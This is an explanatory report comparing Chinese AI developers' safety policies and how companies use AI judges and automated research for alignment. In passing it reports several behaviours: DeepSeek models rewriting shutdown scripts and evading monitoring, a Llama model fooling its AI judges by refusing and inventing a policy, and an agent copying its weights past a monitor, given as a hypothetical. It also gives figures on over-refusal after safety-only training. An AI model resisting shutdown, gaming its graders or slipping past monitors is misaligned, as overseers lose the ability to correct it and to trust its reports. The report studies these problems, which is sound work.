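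## What have Chinese developers published on using AI for alignment?

Chinese companies have published less about alignment than Microsoft or Amazon, and none of the main ones appears to have a public plan for using AI to help with it. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, says it has a strategy for keeping AGI under control but hasn't published it. The more detailed proposals come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and from academics. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, had no safety framework of its own until 3 December 2026.

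### DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk

On that day DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of an internal policy on its website. The company writes that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control in the usual way, and the category includes models that copy or improve themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). So DeepSeek, like Amazon and Microsoft, treats AI that improves AI as a danger.

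DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company plans to test models' abilities and inclinations, and how well its safeguards work. Amazon's threshold for automated research, by contrast, measures only ability.

DeepSeek releases most of its models as open weights and intends to continue. In each of the four risk areas, it will compare a new model with the strongest available open-weight model and the leading closed models, then place the new model in one of three tiers.

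| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line", safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, and an analysis that documents a margin of safety below the red line |

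This comparison makes sense for misuse. If criminals can download a model that writes better malware, a weaker one from DeepSeek gives them little. It makes less sense for loss of control. Suppose the strongest open model can copy itself to another server in eight attempts out of ten but almost never tries unless someone tells it to. A new DeepSeek model succeeds in only six out of ten, but it tries whenever its input mentions a plan to shut it down. The new model would rate L1 because it is less capable, so it wouldn't need the committee's approval, even though it is the more dangerous of the two. DeepSeek's tests of inclination might still catch the problem during the standard assessment.

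DeepSeek's models sometimes resist shutdown. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on tests by a Chinese safety group, which found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

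Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own service, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release. DeepSeek recognises this and will turn those filters off when it tests any model it intends to open. AI oversight is also of limited use to a company like DeepSeek, because an AI monitor can watch a model that runs on the company's servers but not one that runs on someone else's computer. DeepSeek therefore has to train good behaviour into the model, though a user can train it out again.

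None of the news reports on the policy mentions a role for AI in alignment research, though a summary of an internal policy could easily leave one out. DeepSeek argues that openness helps with safety, because defenders can run open models on their own machines and outsiders can build safety tools with them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also publishes versions of its models from partway through training, which lets outside researchers study how a behaviour develops. Chen and colleagues' Claude agents practised on small open models, so this kind of openness can help automated alignment research. But the people who benefit work outside DeepSeek, and the company hasn't said it will do such research itself.

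The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, with outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate models will be independent of those that release them. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. But it relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the tiers apply to models DeepSeek has developed but not yet released. Like Amazon's safeguards, they therefore apply to release and not to internal use.

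### The shared Commitments

Before December, DeepSeek's main public promise on safety was the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which it was among the first 17 companies to sign. The others included Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, ByteDance's cloud business and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but not Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. None of Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud appears to have published its own frontier safety framework or a plan for AI-assisted alignment.

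Signatories promise to set up a safety team with a named leader, attack their own models in tests before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public what their models can and can't do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these promises closely resemble the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under both, companies promise to test for severe threats and be open about their models' limits.

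The sixth commitment, to "vigorously advance" frontier safety research, is the only one that could cover alignment. In the 2024 text, signatories promised to assess risks, including "uncontrollable elements", in new applications such as AI agents and robots. The phrase is vague, but it would cover an agent that ignores an order to stop.

A revised version, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and removed the reference to uncontrollable elements from the sixth. Under the sixth, signatories now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk settings. The organisers presented the revision as strengthening the work on frontier risks, and it may do so for misuse. For alignment it is a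 step back, because the sixth commitment no longer mentions risks that come from the AI system itself.

Neither version mentions alignment research or the use of AI for safety research. The closest wording is the hope that applications of AI will remain "aligned with the principle of AI for good", which concerns what people use AI for. The sixth commitment, on frontier safety research, is broad enough to include automating alignment research but doesn't require it. A company could keep the commitment by studying how criminals might use a chatbot to plan a chemical attack, without ever examining whether its own models follow instructions when nobody is checking.

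Some Chinese developers have also signed the international version, the Seoul commitments. The UK government's announcement of the commitments included a statement by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and MLex (2025) reports that MiniMax and 01.AI were among the companies that joined in February 2025. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute in 2026, more than a year after that deadline, that it had not yet published one.

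### Z.ai's unpublished strategy

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's 2026 survey, mostly by choosing options from a list. When asked whether it had a plan for ensuring that the AGI it is trying to build will remain controllable, safe and beneficial, Z.ai chose "Yes, internally". It said it hadn't published the plan because the field is developing quickly and the solutions are still uncertain.

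That explanation isn't very convincing. Uncertainty is a good reason to label a plan provisional, but other researchers can't improve a plan they haven't seen. The answer is also hard to interpret because companies use the word "plan" loosely. Meta answered the same question by linking to its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which gives AI no role in alignment research. Z.ai's internal document could be a detailed research programme, perhaps with a role for AI, or a list of tests to run before each release.

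Z.ai's answers about its staff suggest that it is closer to the second. The institute asked companies to name the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, and to distinguish the safety of current products from more fundamental work. Z.ai named a Safety Center, which has more than ten technical staff and handles "immediate product safety", including preventing jailbreaks and running classifiers. OpenAI's answer to the same question included a project called "Automating Alignment". Other Z.ai staff may study alignment, but the company had good reason to mention them, because reviewers would use the survey to judge its safety work.

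Z.ai gave more detail about monitoring. It says it has formal risk management for models its own staff use, with lighter requirements than for public releases. It says this covers scheming and automated AI R&D, among other risks. It records all inputs and outputs when its models are used internally and keeps the records for at least 30 days. It analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by an AI to act in the real world. It also monitors outputs live, and when one looks suspicious, software edits it or makes the model generate another.

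Suppose a Z.ai engineer asks an agent to speed up a training script, and the agent also tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. The monitor would have to recognise that the copying was unrelated to the task, block it and ask the agent for a different action. A simple filter might catch an obvious command, but recognising a disguised command takes some understanding of the task. Z.ai may well use a language model for this, but it doesn't say. Either way, this is closer to monitoring at scale than to scalable oversight in the strict sense. The institute found no public description of the system.

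The survey also included principles for keeping models' reasoning readable. Z.ai agreed that models should reason in ways people can understand, and that developers should be careful about training away "undesired reasoning", since a model may learn to hide it instead. OpenAI endorsed only the principle about undesired reasoning. Neither company ticked the box that would have committed it to disclosing how its training affects a model's reasoning.

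These principles protect a tool for oversight but don't assign the oversight to anyone. Since Z.ai didn't endorse disclosure, outsiders also can't check whether it follows the principles when training its models.

### What company leaders have said

In a speech at Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. His roadmap had three stages, none of them about alignment. AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself.

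Alignment matters most when a system improves itself, because a flaw in one version can carry over into the next. Zuckerberg, who also expects AI to improve itself, at least discusses how much computing power people should let it use. The Future of Life Institute found no public strategy at Alibaba Cloud for managing the extreme risks of such systems. It describes Alibaba's current safety work as two layers, one run by the team that builds the Qwen models and the other by the company's security team.

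In November 2025, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a rare public appearance for someone from the company. He said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and that AI companies should warn people about the jobs they are likely to lose. He was candid, but the danger he described comes from AI that does what its owners want.

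Zhang Peng's statement on the Seoul commitments began with AGI's potential to transform many aspects of life. Signing those commitments was a more concrete step than anything Wu or Chen proposed, so it is more disappointing that the framework didn't follow.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory has written much more about alignment than the companies have. In July 2025, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the framework among independent proposals for managing frontier model risks. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks that a developer shouldn't accept. The risks it covers include AI R&D that escapes human control, deception, and self-replication.

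The laboratory has tested other developers' models for these risks. DIGITIMES reports that the laboratory singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's new policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework. DeepSeek has therefore taken part of its safety policy from a state-backed laboratory, which is rare evidence that such documents have an effect in China. It took a list of dangers, which includes automated AI research as something to measure and keep from running out of control.

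The laboratory's longer-term thinking is based on the AI-45° Law, which Yang Chao and colleagues proposed in December 2024. They say development should follow the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. They think the safety of today's AI is well behind its capability.

It is more a principle than a law, because capability and safety have no common unit. If a model's score on a mathematics test rises by ten points and its score on an honesty test rises by five, whether it is on the diagonal depends entirely on how the axes are scaled. The principle still rules out some strategies, such as building a superintelligence first and aligning it afterwards, which would be moving along the capability axis alone.

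Yang and colleagues' roadmap has three layers. In the first, developers train a model to behave roughly as people want. In the second, people can inspect the model's reasoning and intervene in it. In the third, the system reflects on its own reasoning and corrects it. The third layer gives AI a part in keeping itself aligned, which is more than most company frameworks do. But a system with the wrong values would judge itself by those values, so the people inspecting it in the second layer would have to catch what its reflection missed.

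The laboratory applied this idea in its SafeWork-R1 model, from July 2025. Its researchers started with an open Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Separate AI models, called verifiers, scored the answers for safety, values and factual knowledge. If someone asks how to mix two cleaning products, a refusal might score well for safety but give no useful information, while an answer that explained the danger of toxic gas could be both safe and useful.

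The researchers reported an average improvement of about 46% over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. If that result holds more widely, it supports their claim that safety and capability can improve together. It doesn't show that the method would work on a model that could recognise a verifier and tailor its answers to pass.

In SafeWork-R1, AI has a training-and-testing role, while people still design the experiment and interpret the results. The laboratory has published a working example of AI-assisted alignment, but it hasn't given AI the research role that OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind.

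### Yi Zeng's co-alignment

The Chinese proposal that deals most directly with superintelligence comes from Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues argued that existing scalable oversight methods may not be enough for a system much smarter than people. They proposed "co-alignment", which combines external oversight with intrinsic motivation.

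In the outside part, AI has an oversight role. Automated systems help people evaluate and correct the superintelligence in ways people can interpret, and people make the final decision. For the inside part, Zeng and colleagues want AI to develop self-awareness, empathy and an understanding of society, so that it works out what people need and cares about their wellbeing without being told. People and AI would then adapt to each other over time.

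An AI with real concern for people would be safer than one that only follows rules, because it would have a reason to behave well in situations the rules don't cover. But a model trained to appear empathetic can pass most tests of empathy, and skilled manipulators also understand other people's feelings very well. The outside oversight would have to distinguish real concern from the appearance of it, which brings back the difficulty that Zeng and colleagues started with. Mutual adaptation is also risky because, if AI influences what people value while learning to serve those values, people may end up content with whatever is easiest for the AI to provide.

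Zeng and colleagues' co-alignment is mainly about the relationship between people and AI once superintelligence exists, whereas Weston and Foerster's similar-sounding co-improvement at Meta is about who does the research. Co-alignment is an academic position that no Chinese company appears to have adopted.

### The official position

China's government has described its goals for controlling AI in general terms. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in September 2025, says developers should strictly prevent losses of control that could threaten humanity's survival, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI must remain a tool that people control. The government takes the risk seriously, at least in its public statements, and describes it more plainly than many American companies do.

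The Chinese framework requires human control to be permanent, which is almost the opposite of Elon Musk's position. This requirement would be hard to reconcile with a fully automated alignment researcher that chose its own projects, but an AI that ran experiments people had approved would fit fairly easily. People may even need AI's help to stay in control if AI becomes too complex for them to check unaided, but officials have set the goal without specifying how to achieve it.

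The goal also has no legal force. In its summary of Chinese rules on extreme risks from advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute lists speeches and policy guidance, but it found no binding national or local rules and no technical standards, even voluntary or draft ones.

### Passivity, or a different division of labour?

Reviewers for the institute's index criticized the companies' silence, writing that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They urged DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to do their own safety research, and thought any credit these companies earned mostly reflected Chinese regulation. The panel of seven included Yi Zeng, so it was not purely Western, but the institute keeps individual assessments confidential.

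A more charitable reading is that Chinese companies may expect the state to define their duties and see little point in publishing promises of their own. American companies began writing safety frameworks when hardly any law required them, so the frameworks had to substitute for regulation. In China, CAICT, a state research institute, led the work on the revised Commitments and offered the industry a safety governance framework in its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Z.ai's survey answers also fit this reading, since the company says it has a formal plan for AI emergencies and can reach contacts in the relevant government agencies at any hour.

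DeepSeek's ethics committee is another example of a safeguard that at least partly fulfils an existing state requirement, though it looks voluntary. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up such a committee, with at least seven members and one chair. DeepSeek's committee has exactly that structure.

This reading explains why Chinese companies publish so few frameworks, but it works less well for alignment, because the state hasn't set any duties or issued guidance there for companies to defer to. CAICT wrote in its January report that the industry urgently needed an overall, systematic framework for action and that technical defences were still at an exploratory stage. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of institutions that launched the revised Commitments, doesn't have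 much power to fill the gap either. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) think it brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

Chinese companies may also have a commercial reason to say little. DIGITIMES reports that they tend to avoid publicising risks because a model seen as risky has trouble with Chinese regulators and investors. If so, the state's involvement could itself discourage disclosure. A company that announced a programme to align dangerous future systems would be admitting that it expected to build them. DeepSeek's policy openly lists loss of control among its risks, which suggests that this pressure isn't overwhelming.

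The charitable reading is strongest if Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as part of the system. The state-backed laboratory could do the alignment research and companies could adopt the results, as DeepSeek adopted the laboratory's red-line categories. This would be sensible, since it would save each company from repeating the same work. But alignment methods depend on the details of how a company trains its models, so someone inside the company has to adapt and test them. Z.ai, the only one of these companies to describe its safety staff in the survey, named a team that works on the safety of current products.

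## Do these companies already use AI to align their models?

Most of them do, and they describe it in more depth in research papers and technical reports than in their safety frameworks. Meta, Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published work in which one AI model grades, corrects or writes training data for another. Almost all of this work uses AI in the training-and-testing role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists AI feedback among the common methods of alignment training, but scalable oversight only as a promising research direction.

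### How AI feedback works

In AI feedback, a model rates another model's answers instead of people doing so. The model being trained writes several answers to the same request, and a judge model scores each one against written principles. Software converts the scores into rewards, and training adjusts the first model's parameters to make higher-reward answers more likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a typical version at Meta. Their judges scored answers from 0 to 9 under rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. If a judge was 70% inclined to give an 8 and 30% inclined to give a 7, the score was 7.7. The size of the reward depended on how an answer compared with the others to the same request:

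relative reward = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A explains that the user could lose everything and suggests investing less. Answer B praises the user's courage and loyalty. Under the principles, advice should be honest and useful, so a good judge gives A an 8 and B a 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so A's relative reward is (8 − 6) / 2 = 1 and B's is (4 − 6) / 2 = −1. The update makes answers like A more likely and those like B less likely.

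Now suppose the judge favors praise and gives B a 9. The average rises to 8.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, so A's relative reward is −1 and B's is 1. The same training now teaches the model to flatter. The judge preferred the wrong answer by only one point, but the training signal is as strong as before because the formula divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation. A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of requests, but the model learns a consistent preference.

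Language models used as judges can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes apply criteria they weren't given, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026).

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a small Qwen model for safety, using verdicts from its Qwen3Guard classifier as the reward. The classifier can also filter what users type. The model earned 1 if its reasoning and its answer were both safe, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward did not favour helpfulness, the model learned to refuse. In a second version, Alibaba added another model to score helpfulness, and capped the reward at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. The results below are for the model without extended reasoning.

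| Reward used in training | Safe, according to the WildGuard classifier | Safe, according to a larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and few refusals | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The second reward fixed the refusals, but the two graders gave different estimates of how safe the model became. WildGuard's figure implies about one unsafe answer in 50, and the larger Qwen model's figure implies about one in seven. Alibaba sensibly avoided grading the model with the classifier used to train it, but someone would still have to read the disputed answers to find out which grader was right.

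### Training and testing at each company

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an early example from Meta, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own answers and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. After three rounds, the model had improved at both judging answers and following instructions. In the follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also judged its own judgments. In the first round, the researchers removed examples in which the preferred answer was longer than 2,500 characters, presumably because the judge overrated long answers.

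In a later Meta method, one model advises another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained a feedback agent alongside a conversation agent. The conversation agent answers a request, and the feedback agent decides whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly cautious. If it is either, the feedback agent writes a suggestion and the conversation agent tries again. An AI judge checks each attempt, and the conversation agent earns 1 for an answer with neither fault and 0 for any other. The feedback agent's reward depends on how much its advice helped:

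improvement reward = conversation agent's reward after the advice − its reward before

For example, a cautious model might refuse to answer "How can I steal someone's heart?" because of the word "steal". The feedback agent gets a reward of 1 if its advice turns the refusal into a helpful answer, and −1 if its advice spoils a good answer. Zhang and colleagues gave this reward only when the agent had also classified the original answer correctly, because they found that its classifications got worse otherwise.

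The method cut unsafe responses from 39.0% to 4.6% on one set of adversarial prompts, and refusals from 45.3% to 9.9% on a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The feedback agent keeps running after training, so an attacker has to get past both models.

Amazon's researchers have used AI to write safety training data. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to reason about safety rules instead of just learning what to refuse, which was also Meta's aim with Muse Spark. Having people write out such reasoning is slow and expensive, so the researchers used several agents built on an open model. The system first worked out what a user might want, including any hidden intention, and drafted reasoning and an answer. Two agents then took turns correcting the draft against five written policies until they agreed or reached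 the maximum number of rounds. Finally, a "refiner" removed reasoning that was repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies.

Kumarage and colleagues produced 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones this way, and trained two small models on most of them. For a Mistral model with no safety training, the share of safe responses rose from 76% to 96% on prompts like those in the training data, and from 51% to 94% under jailbreak attempts. The other model, from the Qwen family, was safer to begin with but lost more accuracy on general-knowledge questions, falling from 75.8% to 60.5%. Training it on ordinary safe answers lowered its accuracy even further. Another AI model graded the safety of the responses, so the safety figures also depend on that model's judgment.

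The researchers also needed examples of bad reasoning, because one common training method shows a model good and bad responses side by side. They built an "ear-whisperer", an agent that plants a false belief in the model before it starts to reason, and refined it over 100 rounds. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the technique to produce harmful output.

Most of the team worked in Amazon's Nova Responsible AI group, so the unspecified "automated methods" in Amazon's framework may well include something similar. But the experiments used other developers' models, so they don't show how Amazon trains Nova.

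The evidence from DeepSeek is stronger, because the company describes using an AI judge to train the models it releases. This builds on *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a judge to write its own principles for each question, use them to criticise the answers, and score each answer from 1 to 10.

In a preliminary test, the researchers found that having a model write its own principles wasn't enough to improve its judgments. On one set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. They then trained their own judge by rewarding it for picking the answer already known to be best.

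According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 models score their own answers during training on tasks that are hard to verify, using written rubrics. This replaces the conventional judge, a separate model that is trained on many human ratings and outputs only a number. The model learns to answer and to judge at the same time, which DeepSeek says takes only a "minimal" set of human annotations. Much of this scoring concerns general answer quality, but it can also shape how a model behaves.

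The drawback is that the model has the same blind spots when it judges answers as when it writes them. If it wrongly treats two drugs as safe to take together, it may recommend the combination in an answer and then approve that answer as the judge. Human annotations can expose such mistakes, but DeepSeek presents needing fewer human annotations as an advantage.

xAI has disclosed less. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), a product announcement, the company says it used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It doesn't describe the judges or their principles. It reports that people preferred the new model to its predecessor in about 65% of blind comparisons, and that it made fewer factual errors, but the announcement has no result for alignment. Still, this is a more definite use of AI than the undefined "scalable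 model oversight" in xAI's framework.

There is less evidence on Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum describes how authorised Microsoft employees review content on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service when automated classifiers are not confident enough, but this is moderation, not alignment. Microsoft also publishes PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming toolkit that lets testers have one model attack another and a third score the replies. This fits the training-and-testing role, but it doesn't show how Microsoft trains its own models. AI feedback is now so common that it would be surprising if Microsoft used none.

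### How close this comes to oversight

A person can usually tell whether an answer flatters the user or explains how to make a weapon. The judges above mostly save people time on such checks, so they don't fill the oversight role. Meta's feedback agent comes closer than a judge that only gives scores, because it explains what is wrong, but it advises another model, not a person.

Researchers at some of these companies have considered how to supervise models more capable than people. Yuan and colleagues started from the premise that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, because human ratings limit what a model can learn. In the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked how to automate alignment once models surpass human abilities. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote in their ethics statement that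 people should stay involved and that methods like theirs could help to "scale human oversight". They also warned that automated principles and critiques could amplify biases in the training data.

Other developers have also left such ideas at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

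### Whether AI does any alignment research

Of these companies, Meta has come closest to using AI in the research role. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta's FAIR laboratory took up the co-improvement idea and tested how much people still add when an AI agent does research. They asked Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. One tested whether an agent could avoid proposing ideas that had already failed, and another tested whether it could tell if a scientist's rebuttal answered a reviewer's criticism.

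The agent decided how to measure the skill, collected sources, and wrote ten tasks with a reference solution and a grading scheme. Other models and a copy of Muse Spark attempted the tasks, and the agent used the results to revise them over ten rounds. An agent that only tried to make tasks difficult could make them impossible, so Muse Spark also reviewed each version for correctness, feasibility and usefulness. It found in one case that the tasks gave away their answers, and in another that a supposed textbook chapter was a copy of a university school's home page.

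Without human help, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. A one-sentence instruction to build the benchmark on rebuttals lowered Opus's score to 83.1, and detailed instructions with a selection of sources lowered it to 65.9. The unaided score comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. The difference between brief and detailed instructions is better evidence of the effect of human help, because the subject was the same. Li and colleagues expect the balance to change as models improve.

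Designing a benchmark is research, but these benchmarks measure research skill, not alignment, so the agent's work falls just outside the research role. In the same project, Li and colleagues developed HackBench to test whether research agents can pinpoint reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They found that current agents can't do this well enough. Until agents improve, they can't reliably supervise other agents' research.

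Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose SafeWork model used AI only to score answers, has since gone further. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built an automated system that looks for ways to make a model safer, applies the best one and starts again with the improved model. Each round has three stages:

1. Automated attackers try to get unsafe answers from the model, and the system keeps the attacks that work.
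2. The system runs small trials that combine different sources of attacks with different training methods, and shortlists the most promising.
3. It trains the model on the shortlisted recipes at full scale, adjusts the data and settings in response to the results, and adopts the safest version that still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too much.

The last stage limits how much ability a version can lose relative to the original model. If each version were compared only with the one before it, small losses could add up over the rounds until they were serious. The loop ends if no version passes.

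Zheng and colleagues applied the system to four open models, then tested them with an attack method it had not trained against. The attack's average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, so the improvement extends beyond the attacks used in training. The attack succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models they compared.

The system fills the research role only narrowly. It tries out recipes, runs experiments and acts on the results, but the search procedure and the tests stay fixed. It works on resistance to jailbreaks, which is mostly about users who want a model to misbehave. Hidden goals of the model's own would be much harder to score.

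In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's automated researchers also worked towards benchmarks chosen in advance. None of the companies covered here appears to have published an equivalent experiment, and Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't control how these companies train their models.

### When people can't check the judge

To align much stronger systems this way, a developer would have to trust the judge on work that people can't check. The Meta study by Liu and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that this trust will be easy to establish. They treated a fairly capable open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct scores and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then used these judges to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

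Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first earned higher and higher rewards but got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b, because they had learned to exploit the judges. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, since the models trained with them also got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

When the researchers read the models' outputs, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. gpt-oss-120b rated these responses highly. So did GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small judges' instructions already contained a rule meant to prevent such tricks.

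The Llama model fooled much more capable judges, so a developer can't assume that a judge is reliable just because it is more capable than the model it grades. An ordinary test of the judges wouldn't have given much warning either, because after training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how often they agreed with gpt-oss-120b than in the models they produced.

People caught the trick because it is easy to tell a refusal from a poem. If the model had instead been writing a long technical argument that its successor was safe to release, human readers might well have missed a flaw that the judge missed.

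A more optimistic view is that steadily improving the judges will solve the problem. Judges are improving, and developers can make them better by using more computation on each case. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek raised their judge's average accuracy from 69.9% to 72.8% by having it judge each case up to 32 times and using another model to select which verdicts to count. On one benchmark, a simple vote among 32 verdicts made this 27-billion-parameter judge about as accurate as one with 671 billion parameters.

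*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a broader version of this hope, in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. If the gap between generations stays small, the necessary research may stay within the current generation's abilities. On this view, a company needs judges good enough for its next model, but doesn't need to know today how to align a superintelligence. Ordinary product work gives it a strong reason to build those judges.

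This could be right, and it makes the companies' routine work more relevant to the long-term problem than their frameworks suggest. But the chain only works if the first model isn't secretly working against its developers, and if they can tell whether the judges are improving. DeepSeek could measure its judge's progress because it already knew which answers were best. When the best answers aren't known, it is hard to tell whether a judge has become more accurate or just more convincing.

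Before they face systems they can't check, developers could plant known errors in difficult work, see whether an AI judge finds them, and decide in advance what to do if it doesn't. HackBench is a step toward this, but Meta has not said it will delay any use of AI judges until its agents do better on it.

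## Does silence in these documents show that there is no plan?

Silence in a safety framework is weak evidence that a company has no plan, because none of the main rules on frameworks requires a plan. Silence across a company's papers, blog posts and interviews is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the company would be to publish a plan if it had one. For example, DeepSeek posted a summary of an internal risk policy on 3 December 2026, and it probably already had that policy the day before, when it was still silent about it.

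### What a framework has to contain

Sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks when they agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These commitments are voluntary. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is also voluntary, and companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

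California and New York have gone further and passed laws. California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires companies to describe them "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

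| Rules | What a framework has to describe | Closest point to alignment research | What a company may keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessments, thresholds, mitigations, and what the company will do if a model passes a threshold | Continued investment in better risk assessment and mitigation; research on "societal risks" | Details that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the public benefit is too small |
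| EU code of practice | When the company will run extra tests, its risk tiers, the mitigations for each tier, and who is responsible | "Planned" mitigations, in outline | Most of the detail, since companies publish only summaries |
| California's SB 53 | Ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security, incidents and internal use | Managing the risk that a model used internally gets round oversight | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
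| New York's RAISE Act | The same ten topics | The same | The same |

None of these rules requires a plan for alignment research, AI-assisted or not. METR found nine common elements in the frameworks it compared, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and an alignment research plan wasn't one of them.

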